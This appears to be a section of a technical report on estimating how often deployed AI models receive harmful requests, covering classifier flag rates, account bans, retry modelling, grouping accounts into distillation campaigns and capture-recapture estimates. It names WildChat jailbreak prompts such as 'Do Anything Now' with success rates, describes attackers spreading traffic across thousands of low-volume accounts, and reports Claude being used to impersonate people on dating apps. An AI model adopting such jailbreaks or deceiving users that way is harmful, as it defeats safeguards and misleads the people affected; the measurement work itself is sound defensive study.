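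It is not clear how many of the flags on live traffic were correct. Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as a share of all production queries, but *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the same work, calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries". If the summary is literally correct, every flag in the 0.05% was a false alarm, and the figure contains no information about harmful requests.

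A flag rate of 0.05% could consist entirely of false alarms or mostly of real harmful queries, depending on a small difference in the classifier's specificity. Among a million queries, that rate means 500 flags. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless queries, all 500 are false alarms. If it wrongly flags 0.01%, about 100 are false alarms and 400 are real. To tell which is the case, the developer would need people to check a sample of the flags. Even then, the count would leave out every harmful query the classifier missed, and successful attackers' queries are the most likely to be missed.

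The same request can also trigger a false alarm at one time and not at another. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, published by Understanding AI, reports that when Claude Fable 5 was asked "What is protein?", the safety filter switched the conversation to a less capable model. Asked again within a few days, the question got a normal answer. False-positive rates also differ by category. An Anthropic help page says that, as of September 2026, they were lowest for the classifiers covering biology, distillation (using one model's outputs to train another) and the development of frontier models. A total count of flags across categories therefore mixes signals of different quality.

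### OpenAI's test of WildChat

If WildChat resembled current traffic closely enough, outsiders could use it to estimate what developers see. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a version of this idea at OpenAI in June 2026. They took about 100,000 random WildChat conversations, deleted the final reply in each and had five recent OpenAI models write a new one. A language model then judged the new replies in 19 categories, eleven for disallowed content, such as extremism or help with biological weapons, and eight for misbehaviour by the model, such as lying about its tools. They compared the results with OpenAI's own estimates, which were based on roughly 200,000 or more production conversations per model.

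The predictions were more accurate than the age of the data would suggest. Ninety-five percent of the predicted rates were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate, and the typical error was around a factor of three or four. The true rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so WildChat could be used to separate common failures from rare ones. But when the predicted rate was 0.01%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.001% to 0.11%, which is too wide a range for deciding how many reviewers to hire.

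Like Anthropic's harmless response rate, these rates describe the models' replies, not how often users make harmful requests. For disallowed content, the rate of bad replies is roughly the share of conversations with a harmful request multiplied by the chance that the model complies. A bad-reply rate of 0.001% could mean that one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful request and the model complies with 1% of them. It could also mean that harmful requests are a tenth as common, at one conversation in 10,000, and the model complies with 10% of them.

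The result is still indirect evidence about requests. If WildChat had a hundred times too many requests for violent content, the predicted rate of violent replies would probably have been far too high, so the mix of topics in ordinary chat may not be far off. For six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. None of those six concerns misuse, but the larger errors suggest that a log of short chats from 2023 and 2024 is a poor guide to what people now ask agents to do.

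Drawing conversations at random also removes the order in which they arrived. Even perfectly accurate predicted rates would have been the same whether a service's harmful requests came steadily all month or all in a single night.

### Banned accounts

Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025), and 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, January 2026). For the first half of 2026, it reported 11.4 million, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, July 2026).

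| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The description of what counts toward the total also changed. In both 2025 editions, Anthropic wrote that it acts against users who break its usage policy. In both 2026 editions, it added its consumer and commercial terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves. The total can therefore include people who used Claude from an unsupported country but never sent a harmful request.

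This wider wording was already there in January 2026, when Anthropic reported 1.45 million, so it doesn't explain the jump to 11.4 million. Anthropic may have since begun enforcing its country rules much more strictly, gained users, improved its detection, or encountered a few operators who opened millions of accounts. The totals fit any of these explanations, because Anthropic doesn't break them down by reason or give the number of active accounts alongside them.

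Ban counts are an even less direct measure of how often harmful requests arrive than flag counts. The 2026 total averages about 63,000 bans a day, but that average could come from steady enforcement or from a few large sweeps. The date of a ban shows when Anthropic acted, which may be long after the account's first harmful request. One ban can follow a single request or thousands, and one actor can lose many accounts.

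Appeals give some idea of how many bans were mistaken. The share that succeeded roughly tripled in 2026, which could mean that Anthropic made more errors or that it banned different kinds of users. Appeals equaled only about 3.5% of bans, and the people who appealed are unlikely to be typical, since a person with one account has more reason to appeal than an operator with thousands who can open more. Some wrongly banned users never appeal, so the 42,000 reversals are probably a minimum for the number of mistaken bans.

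Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse material show that detection methods and units can change along with the thing being counted. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. At the start of 2025 it described comparing uploads with a database of known images, and by the January 2026 edition it had added classifiers, which can find images that no database contains. For the first half of 2026 it counted 15,079 "reports" instead of pieces of content. The classifier for new material accounted for 2,018 of these, so it explains little of the latest rise. Matches with known images made up 12,614, but the change of unit makes it hard to tell how much they grew.

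Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025, and only the Claude.ai features that fall under the Act. Its counts overlap in time with the worldwide ban totals, so adding the two would count some enforcement twice.

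## How much do repeated attempts inflate the count?

A count of harmful requests will count some people several times, because someone who gets a refusal and rewords the request nine times adds ten to the total. The inflation depends on how often the model refuses and how often people then try again. It could easily be a factor of three or four, but there is little evidence about how persistent people with harmful aims are.

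### Callers who redial

The Bell System, the American telephone network, saved money during the Second World War by providing fewer trunks (the lines that connect exchanges) for the same traffic. *An Aspect of the Dialing Behavior of Subscribers* (1948) warns that below a certain number of trunks, congestion "gets beyond control". This is partly because blocked callers redial, which keeps the equipment busy and blocks more callers.

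Repeated calls can make demand look much larger than it is. Lee's *Estimating Toll-Free Telephone Demand* reports that the US tax agency's telephone helpline received over 120 million call attempts in fiscal year 1992 and answered roughly 35 million, or about 3.4 attempts for every answered call. Presumably far fewer than 120 million taxpayers wanted help, but the number of attempts doesn't show how many did.

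Telephone engineers model repeated attempts with a retrial queue. *Standard and Retrial Queueing Systems* (Artalejo and Falin, 2002) describes the basic version, in which first attempts, called primary calls, arrive as a Poisson process. A caller who finds every line busy joins an imaginary waiting area called the orbit and calls again after a random delay. The exchange therefore receives a mixture of primary and repeated calls, and only the primary calls reflect the underlying demand. Artalejo and Falin quote the telephone engineer Leendert Kosten's view that any theoretical result ignoring repetition "should be considered suspect".

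In this terminology, fresh attempts are the fresh demand on a deployed model, and adding retries gives the total demand. The arithmetic is easier than for telephones because retries don't normally make a safety filter refuse a larger share of requests, whereas repeated calls tie up lines and make the next call more likely to fail.

### Requests per aim

Suppose a model refuses each harmful request with probability *b*, and a person who gets a refusal tries again with probability *r*. An answer ends the matter. Every aim produces a first request. It produces a second only if the model refuses the first and the person retries, which has probability *br*. A third request requires the same thing to happen twice, with probability (*br*)², and so on. Adding these up gives the average number of requests per aim:

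$$1 + br + (br)^2 + (br)^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - br}$$

With *r* at 0.8 and *b* at 0.90, each aim produces 3.6 requests on average. If the developer improves the model so that it refuses 98% of harmful requests, the average rises to 4.6. The count of harmful requests then rises by 30%, even though there are no new attackers and fewer aims end in an answer.

The developer multiplies total requests by 1 − *br* to get the number of fresh attempts. If the model received 1,000 harmful requests in a week and refused 900 of them, an *r* of 0.8 implies 280 fresh attempts and 720 retries.

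The formula leaves out people who come back after getting an answer, perhaps because it was vague or wrong. Call centres have the same two kinds of returning customer. Ding, Koole and van der Mei (2015), in *On the estimation of the true demand in call centers*, distinguish redials, by people who hung up before anyone answered, from reconnects, by people who got an answer and called again. If *s* is the probability of returning after an answer, the average becomes

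$$\frac{1}{1 - br - (1 - b)s}$$

Ding and colleagues simulated a call centre where half of the callers who gave up redialed and a fifth of those who got an answer called back. With 20 agents, 49% of calls ended with the caller giving up, and the centre received 5,669 calls in a day. With 40 agents, 0.7% ended that way, and the total fell to 4,628. The number of fresh calls hardly changed (3,705 and 3,689). The formula reproduces both totals to within about five calls. A manager who looked only at the total would have concluded that demand fell by 18%, when the drop came from adding agents. A developer who tightens a filter can make the opposite mistake and interpret additional retries as an increase in attacks.

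A constant *r* also ignores that people tire of trying. Artalejo and Falin use a persistence function, which gives a separate probability of trying again after each failed attempt. Suppose people retry with probability 0.8 after the first and second refusals but always give up after the third. The average is then 2.2 requests per aim at *b* = 0.90 and 2.4 at *b* = 0.98, an increase of 7%, compared with 30% under a constant *r*. How much a better filter inflates the count therefore depends mostly on the people who keep trying after many refusals.

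### A few very persistent people

Most people probably give up quickly, while a few hardly ever do. Suppose 95% of aims belong to people who retry with probability 0.5, and 5% belong to people who retry, themselves or through scripts, with probability 0.99.

| | *b* = 0.90 | *b* = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per aim, *r* = 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Requests per aim, *r* = 0.99 | 9.2 | 33.6 |
| Requests per aim, all aims | 2.2 | 3.5 |
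| Share of requests from the persistent 5% | 21% | 47% |

The better filter raises the total by 62%, and the persistent group accounts for about 90% of that increase. At *b* = 0.90, a persistent person usually gets an answer within about ten tries and stops. At *b* = 0.98, an answer takes 50 tries on average, so how long people continue depends much more on their patience.

An *r* of 0.99 is plausible for a script. The large actor in the invented day sent 900 requests for 12 aims, or 75 per aim, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.987 if the model refused all of them. But the results are very sensitive to *r* when it is this close to 1. If the persistent group had an *r* of 0.95, its share of requests at *b* = 0.98 would be 28% instead of 47%.

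A developer who measured only the overall retry rate would get a misleading forecast. In this example, people retry after 60% of refusals when *b* = 0.90. Putting 0.60 into the formula gives the correct current average of 2.2 requests per aim, but it predicts an average of 2.4 after *b* improves to 0.98, when the true figure is 3.5. The forecast is too low because persistent people receive a larger share of the refusals under the stricter filter, which raises the overall retry rate to 73%.

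### Why total counts are not enough

A week's totals aren't enough to work out both *r* and the number of fresh attempts. The week above, with 1,000 requests and 900 refusals, fits 280 fresh attempts if *r* is 0.8, 550 if *r* is 0.5 and 1,000 if nobody retries.

A second week helps only if the developer can assume something about how demand changed. Suppose a new filter goes live and the next week brings 1,296 harmful requests, of which the model refuses 1,270. All of these explanations fit both weeks:

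| Explanation | *r* | Fresh attempts before | Fresh attempts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of aims, many retries | 0.8 | 280 | 280 |
| 10% more aims, slightly fewer retries | 0.7 | 370 | 407 |
| 30% more aims, no retries | 0 | 1,000 | 1,296 |

If the developer knows that the number of fresh attempts stayed the same, the counts from the two weeks give *r* = 0.8 exactly. But if fresh attempts grew by 10%, the estimate of fresh attempts in the first week would rise from 280 to 370. The share of people who return after an answer is also unknown. If it is a fifth, and fresh attempts were constant, the same counts imply 224 fresh attempts and an *r* of 0.84.

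Ding and colleagues also found this for call centres. Daily totals of answered and abandoned calls aren't enough to determine fresh demand, the redial probability and the reconnect probability together, but if one is known, the other two can be estimated. They tested this on two types of call to the city of Rotterdam in 2012, for which phone numbers also let them follow individual callers. Given the true reconnect probability, their method estimated redial probabilities of 0.54 and 0.49, against actual values of 0.49 and 0.40. Its estimates of fresh calls were within about 3% of the actual number on average.

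The estimate would be less accurate for harmful requests. Callers gave up on only about a tenth of these calls, so an error in the redial probability hardly affected the result. When a model refuses 98% of requests, retries make up most of the total. If the true number of fresh attempts were 216 per 1,000 requests, an error of 0.09 in *r*, like the larger of the two in Rotterdam, would reduce the estimate to 128, which is 41% too low.

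*Estimation of retrial rate in a retrial queue* estimates how quickly blocked callers try again. It has to do this indirectly, because even detailed records of a telephone line don't show how many people are waiting to redial. An AI developer can try to find retries directly, since its logs contain the text of every request and usually an account identifier.

### Linking retries in logs

The usual clues that a request is a retry are the account, the time between requests and how similar the requests are in meaning. A developer might call a request a retry if it comes from the same account within a day of a refusal and is for nearly the same thing, but each of these conditions can misclassify requests.

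Grouping requests by account fails to link requests from a person who switches accounts, and it can combine requests from different people who share one. The Rotterdam data had a similar gap because about 20% of phone numbers were missing, and Ding and colleagues removed those calls from the analysis. WildChat's scrambled IP addresses have both problems, since a whole office may share one address and a person's address may change when they switch networks.

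The time limit is also a compromise. A short limit counts people who come back the next morning as new, while a long one can merge attempts that had separate aims. Most of the Rotterdam callers who returned did so on the same day, soon after the first call, so Ding and colleagues counted any later call as new. A developer could plot the delays between attempts in its own logs and set the limit where returns become rare. Attackers may well wait longer than people calling about a municipal service, especially if they suspect someone is watching the account.

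To compare meanings, a developer can convert each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. Two lists that point in the same direction have a cosine similarity of 1. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of how users respond to refusals, uses a cutoff of 0.95 to group near-duplicate prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log that doesn't identify senders. A cutoff of 0.85 would treat two prompts in that log as the same request, although one asks for something to say when cursing at neighbours and the other for something to say when destroying someone's house. Their similarity is 0.90 because both fill in the same template. But a strict cutoff misses someone who puts the same aim into a completely different story.

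Language models can also read whole conversations and judge whether a message repeats an earlier request, but they make mistakes. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to find messages in which users reacted to the previous answer, for example by rephrasing their request. It found only 36% of the messages that human annotators had marked, and 61% of the messages it picked were correct. These figures cover praise and complaints as well as rephrasing, and newer models would probably do better. Still, a developer should check a sample by hand before relying on a model to link repeated requests.

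Missed links raise the estimate and false links lower it, but the two errors rarely cancel out. In the week with 280 fresh attempts and 720 retries, if the developer finds only 80% of the retries, the other 144 are counted as fresh attempts. The estimate rises to 424, which is 51% too high, and the measured *r* falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If the developer instead finds every retry but wrongly links 10% of the fresh attempts to earlier requests, the estimate falls to 252, only 10% too low. Missed links cause the larger error here because there are more retries to miss. The hand check should therefore include requests that the method left unlinked.

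### What people do after a refusal

There is little evidence on how much repeated attempts inflate the count, and almost none about people with confirmed harmful aims. The most detailed figures come from Kireyev, who studied English conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M from 2023 to 2025. Language models often refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one, partly by chance, so Kireyev could compare what users did after each response. The comparison covered prompts with at least a slight moderation score. A refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of 13 groups of conversations and had no clear effect in the other six.

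Most people in these logs didn't continue the conversation after a refusal. Of about 22,200 conversations that began with one, 3,046 (14%) had another user message. A language model sorted the messages that contained text:

| Next message after a refusal | Share |
|---|---|
| Retries or rephrases the request | 58% |
| Escalates, for example with a jailbreak or threats | 20% |
| Changes the topic | 10% |
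| Complains without retrying | 8% |
| Thanks, small talk or other | 4% |

Another 395 messages were empty, which made the model generate a new reply. If we count those and the first two rows as retries, people retried in the same conversation after about 11% of refusals. With an *r* of 0.11, retries would inflate the count by only 12% even if the model refused 98% of harmful requests.

The true *r* is probably higher, because this figure leaves out people who pasted the same request into a new conversation, which seems to have been common. In the largest group, 93% of conversations came from addresses that appeared more than once. When Kireyev matched refused prompts with similar answered ones, 77% to 84% of the pairs in the three largest WildChat groups came from a single address. The pairs don't show which request came first, so they can't give a retry rate. The prompts also include much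 fiction and role-play, and the users of these free sites may not be typical.

One of those groups, conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, does look like the mixture of casual and persistent people described above. Refusals there increased further messages by an estimated 8 points, although the uncertainty range ran from −6 to +22. Of the messages that followed refusals, 41% were empty, compared with at most 5.5% in any other group. In the matched-pair comparison, the increase fell from 7 points to 2 when Kireyev allowed only pairs from different users. Kireyev attributes the increase to persistent users who tried to get past refusals.

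Harmless users also try again, often because an answer was poor. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of the replies they sampled, and that users mostly reacted to unsatisfactory answers. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), people reported whether their own conversations had succeeded. Failed conversations averaged 6.1 user messages, compared with 3.1 in successful ones. These were ordinary tasks, so the difference is weak evidence about attackers, but it suggests that returning after an answer is too common to leave out of the formula.

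Some harmless requests look harmful, and retries multiply the false alarms. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student on a social media marketing course who asks how to impersonate a public figure. After a refusal, such a person might explain the purpose, ask again with more context, reword the question or argue. If a classifier misreads each version, one student produces several false flags. The study's conversations are simulated, so they show what harmless persistence can look like but not how common it is.

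People can also take a refused request to another company. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study about refusals in mental health conversations, one participant switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused their requests. That person would appear in OpenAI's logs to have given up, while Google would record a new attempt.

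## How should requests from one attacker's many accounts be counted?

Every request from an attacker's many accounts should count toward the total, but the accounts should count as one actor. This requires the developer to work out which accounts belong to the same attacker. The published cases suggest this is hard, because some campaigns use thousands of accounts that each send no more requests than an ordinary user would.

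### What Anthropic has reported

The largest published cases involve distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) says that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer). It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

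In September, Anthropic reported a much larger campaign, attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba. At the reported peak, more than 3,500 accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges in one day, or roughly 850 per account. Anthropic also said that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about 6 per account per day.

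A developer who looked for accounts sending over 100 requests a day would notice the average Alibaba account at that peak but not the average Moonshot account. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because it uses Alibaba's busiest day but Moonshot's ten-day average. Over the three months, though, Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, which would still be about 470 for each of 3,500 accounts.

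Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier count for Alibaba, from a letter Anthropic wrote in June. The table compares this count with the September figures.

| Company, as attributed by Anthropic | Exchanges | Period | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (September report) | Nearly 3 million | Peak day | Over 3,500 | About 850 |
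| Zhipu | 770,609 | Ten days in June | 273 | About 280 |
| Alibaba (June letter) | Over 28.8 million | April 22 to June 5 | Almost 25,000 | About 26 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | Ten days | 5,380 | About 6 |

The two Alibaba figures differ by a factor of more than 30, partly because the June letter counts every account used over 45 days. If each account lasted five days and was then replaced, only about 2,800 would have been active at once, each sending about 230 requests a day. A developer judging whether accounts look ordinary should divide a day's requests by the number of accounts active that day.

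All of these figures rely on Anthropic's own attributions, which outsiders can't check from the totals. Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter. China's Commerce Ministry said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusing Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. In a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), it also argued that companies in both countries commonly use distillation.

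Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported in July, before Anthropic published its September figures, that some outside researchers were also sceptical of US claims about one Moonshot model because they saw a lack of evidence. US security agencies have since made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

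### Whether copying a model counts as harmful

Some policies may not count unauthorised copying of a model as harmful. The campaigns mostly sought help with coding, data analysis and reasoning, which are ordinary uses of Claude. In February, Anthropic described the campaigns as violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions. A developer would count hardly any of these requests if its policy covers only dangerous content, but all of them if it also forbids unauthorised training.

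Whether the policy counts copying campaigns as harmful can affect the estimate more than everything else. Suppose a service receives 1 billion requests a day, and 500,000 of them (0.05%) are harmful under the narrower policy. If 3 million of the remaining requests come from one actor's copying campaign, the broader policy raises the harmful share to 0.35%, seven times as high, but adds only one actor to the count.

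The requests that Moonshot allegedly passed on are harder to classify because each has two senders. Anthropic says that one of Moonshot's customers, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted camera records of one person's movements and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. A policy against surveillance might class that request as harmful whoever delivered it, and the relevant actor would be the customer. If the developer is counting unauthorised copying instead, the relevant actor would be Moonshot. A developer can record both by labelling each request with what it asks for and which organisation delivered it.

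### Agents and copied prompts

A cluster of similar requests can come from one actor with many accounts, a software agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of requests, or unconnected people who copy the same prompt from the internet.

Agents multiply requests because they work in steps. After running a program or opening a file, an agent usually sends the result to the model in a new request. In one espionage case in the September report, an agent divided work among many other agents running in parallel, and a search for software flaws involved thousands of calls to a program that analyses code.

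An agent's software usually resends the earlier conversation with each request, so a classifier that reads all of it may flag the same instruction repeatedly. If an agent takes 400 requests to carry out one harmful instruction, the log could contain 400 requests flagged as harmful, even though the attacker made only one fresh attempt. The other 399 are not retries, because they don't follow a refusal or an unsatisfactory answer. A developer can avoid this inflation by counting tasks instead of requests. It must count harmless traffic the same way, or the harmful share will be too low.

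Automated traffic can also look natural. Anthropic reports that the operator of more than 20 dating apps used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real ones. Claude wrote roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks, about 7,000 an hour. Many were presumably replies to something a real person had just written, so their timing may have followed the habits of thousands of unconnected people. By the Palm–Khintchine result, such traffic could pass a dispersion test even though one company was responsible for all of it. Reading any single exchange would not have revealed the deception either.

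Copied prompts cause the opposite problem, because many actors can look like one. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), who introduced the *WildChat* chat log, found that many of its jailbreak prompts were exact copies of text circulating online. They counted the seven most prominent and treated an attempt as successful if either of two toxicity classifiers flagged the model's reply.

| Prompt | Occurrences | Users | Occurrences per user | Success rate |
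|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |

Together the seven prompts appear 9,845 times, from at most 1,297 users, counted by IP address. The true number is probably lower, because some users will have tried more than one prompt, and IP addresses don't match people exactly. The per-user averages may also hide a few heavy users. For example, one person could have sent a large part of the 3,903 Narotica prompts.

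The two prompts that worked least often also had the fewest occurrences per user. If people had mainly been retrying after failures, the less successful prompts should have had more repeats. Seven prompts are too few to be sure, but many people seem to have found a prompt that worked and kept using it. Those repeats are new uses of a successful method, so a model of retries after refusals would leave them out.

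A developer who treated identical text as proof of a single actor would count the 531 users of Do Anything Now as one campaign. Other evidence can help distinguish one actor with many accounts from strangers who copied the same post. One actor's accounts may share payment details or start and stop at the same time, whereas strangers usually share only the text. An agent's requests tend to come from one account and refer to one task.

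### Grouping accounts into campaigns

Developers group accounts by what they share. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts used shared payment methods and coordinated their timing. In the Alibaba case, Anthropic attributed the activity to one coordinated effort because the accounts used the same fixed prompt, according to Exame.

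A developer can link two accounts whenever the evidence that they belong together is strong enough, then treat all accounts connected directly or through other accounts as one campaign.

The rarer true links between accounts are, the more evidence is needed to establish one. Suppose one actor is behind both accounts in only 1 of every 100,000 pairs. Half of those pairs share an IP address, compared with 1 in 1,000 unrelated pairs. A shared address multiplies the odds of a true link by 500, but the odds are still only about 1 to 200, so nearly all links based on addresses alone would be false. If a shared payment card is 300,000 times as common among true pairs as among unrelated ones, a shared card alone raises the odds to 3 to 1. Both clues together raise the odds to 1,500 to 1, but only if the clues are independent. They may not be, since colleagues in one office may well share both an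 address and a company card.

Even a tiny error rate produces many false links when there are many accounts. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs. If the developer wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million, it will create about 50 false links, and any one of them could join two entire campaigns.

When services resell access to a model, analysts are more likely to mistake several users for one attacker. Anthropic describes one network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. In September, Anthropic said some of the accounts it connected to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Attributing everything in those accounts to Alibaba would not change the total but would overstate Alibaba's share.

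Sometimes several actors share one account. Anthropic found an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of those customers used it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A stolen API key causes a similar problem, since the attacker's requests appear under an innocent customer's account. In both cases, the developer has to separate requests within the account, for example by session or subject.

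Developers also miss links between accounts. Moonshot's February campaign used hundreds of accounts of several types, which Anthropic says made it harder to recognise as a single operation.

The two kinds of error affect different figures. On the invented day, one actor sent 900 harmful requests through 30 accounts, and 100 unconnected people sent one each. The table shows what the developer would report if it left 10 of the actor's accounts out of the campaign, or if it wrongly added 40 of the unconnected people to it.

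| Grouping | Actors reported | Harmful requests outside the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 101 | 100 |
| Ten accounts left out | 111 | 400 |
| 40 people wrongly added | 61 | 60 |

Missing the ten accounts hardly changes the number of actors, but it makes harmful requests outside the campaign look four times as common as they are. Adding the 40 people makes both figures about 40% too low. Which error is worse depends on what the developer wants to know, so no single threshold for linking accounts suits every purpose. A developer could calculate the figures with a strict and a loose threshold and publish the range for each.

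### Estimating how many campaigns nobody found

Even perfect grouping leaves out campaigns that nobody has detected. Capture–recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, can estimate how many there are. A biologist catches some fish, marks and releases them, and later catches more. If a third of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a third of the population.

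A developer can use two detection channels in place of the two catches. Suppose automatic classifiers find 60 campaigns in three months and investigators working from outside tips find 40, with 20 campaigns on both lists. The investigators found 20 of the classifiers' 60, or a third. If they also found a third of all campaigns, then their 40 imply 120 in total:

$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 40}{20} = 120$$

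Here *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of campaigns that each channel found, and *m* is the number that both found. The two lists contain 80 different campaigns, so by this estimate another 40 went undetected. Because the lists are short, chance alone could make the estimate quite inaccurate. A standard version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives 118, with a 95% interval from about 90 to 146.

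The estimate assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that a campaign on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. In practice, both channels probably tend to catch the same campaigns, because a large, careless operation triggers more classifiers and also generates more tips. This makes the estimate too low. The following numbers show how:

| Campaigns | True number | Found by classifiers | Found by investigators | Found by both |
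|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50 | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| Small | 100 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| All | 150 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The channels are independent within each size group, and the totals are the same 60, 40 and 20 as before, but there are 150 campaigns. The classifiers' list consists mostly of large campaigns, which investigators also find more easily. Investigators therefore found a third of that list but only 27% of all campaigns. Assuming they found a third of all campaigns gives an estimate of 120, which is 20% too low.

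Applying the formula to each group separately gives the right answer here, 50 large campaigns and 100 small ones. But a developer can only group campaigns by differences it can observe, and each group needs enough campaigns for the overlap to be meaningful. The formula also leaves out any type of campaign that neither channel can detect.

Other problems raise the estimate instead. If the developer bans a campaign as soon as the classifiers find it, investigators may never find it. If that kept 10 of the 20 shared campaigns off the investigators' list, the list would shrink to 30 and the overlap to 10, and the estimate would rise to 180. Poor record matching also raises the estimate. If the two teams describe five of the 20 shared campaigns so differently that nobody notices the match, the estimate rises to 160.

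WildChat allows a rough test of the method on single messages. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user messages, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 6.05%, and 3.73% were flagged by both. The formula gives an estimate that 13.2% of messages were toxic, compared with the 10.46% that at least one tool flagged. Zhao and colleagues checked examples that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, which suggests that each tool misses many toxic messages.

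The 13.2% estimate depends heavily on the number of false alarms, though. If a fifth of the messages that only one tool flagged were harmless, the estimate would fall to 10.8%. A developer applying the method to campaigns should therefore confirm that the campaigns on each list are real before comparing the lists. The 13.2% could also be too low, because both tools probably detect blatant messages more easily than subtle ones.

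### Reporting rates with and without campaigns

Developers should report the harmful share of requests both with and without the campaigns they have identified. The rate with campaigns describes what the service received. The rate without them better shows whether harmful use is becoming more common among other users, because one large actor can't change it much unless the developer fails to link some of its accounts.

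To calculate the rate without campaigns, the developer should remove each campaign's harmful requests from the harmful count and all of its requests, including harmless ones, from the total. The developer should also report how it linked accounts, how many campaigns it removed and whether it counts unauthorised copying as harmful. It shouldn't use this rate to measure danger, because the rate may leave out the most capable attackers.

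Developers should date both rates, because they may keep finding links between accounts long after the requests arrived. The two Alibaba counts may be an example. Anthropic's June letter covered 28.8 million exchanges up to June 5, an average of 640,000 a day. The September count ran from May to the end of July. Even if it included all of those exchanges, the other 122 million would have had to arrive in the last eight weeks, at about 2.2 million a day. Either the campaign's daily volume more than tripled, or Anthropic later linked more of the earlier traffic to it. If late links are common, the rate without campaigns will usually be too high for recent weeks, and developers should revise it as they identify more accounts.

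## Which statistical models describe bursts of harmful requests?

A constant-rate Poisson process has one parameter, which sets both the mean and the variance of the counts. Four common models let the variance exceed the mean, and each explains bursts differently. The rate may vary from hour to hour (negative binomial), campaigns may arrive at random with many requests each (compound Poisson), the rate may switch between hidden states (Markov-modulated Poisson), or each request may make others more likely (Hawkes). Counts alone rarely show which explanation is right. A developer who can link requests into campaigns should probably start with the compound Poisson model, because its parameters can be measured directly from the logs.

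### Negative binomial counts

Suppose the rate of harmful requests changes from hour to hour and follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive numbers. If each hour's count is Poisson given that hour's rate, the counts follow a negative binomial distribution:

$$P(X = x) = \frac{\Gamma(x+k)}{x!\,\Gamma(k)} \left(\frac{k}{k+m}\right)^k \left(\frac{m}{k+m}\right)^x$$

Here *m* is the mean, *k* controls the burstiness and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The variance is *m* + *m*²/*k*, so counts are burstier when *k* is small, and the distribution approaches the Poisson as *k* grows.

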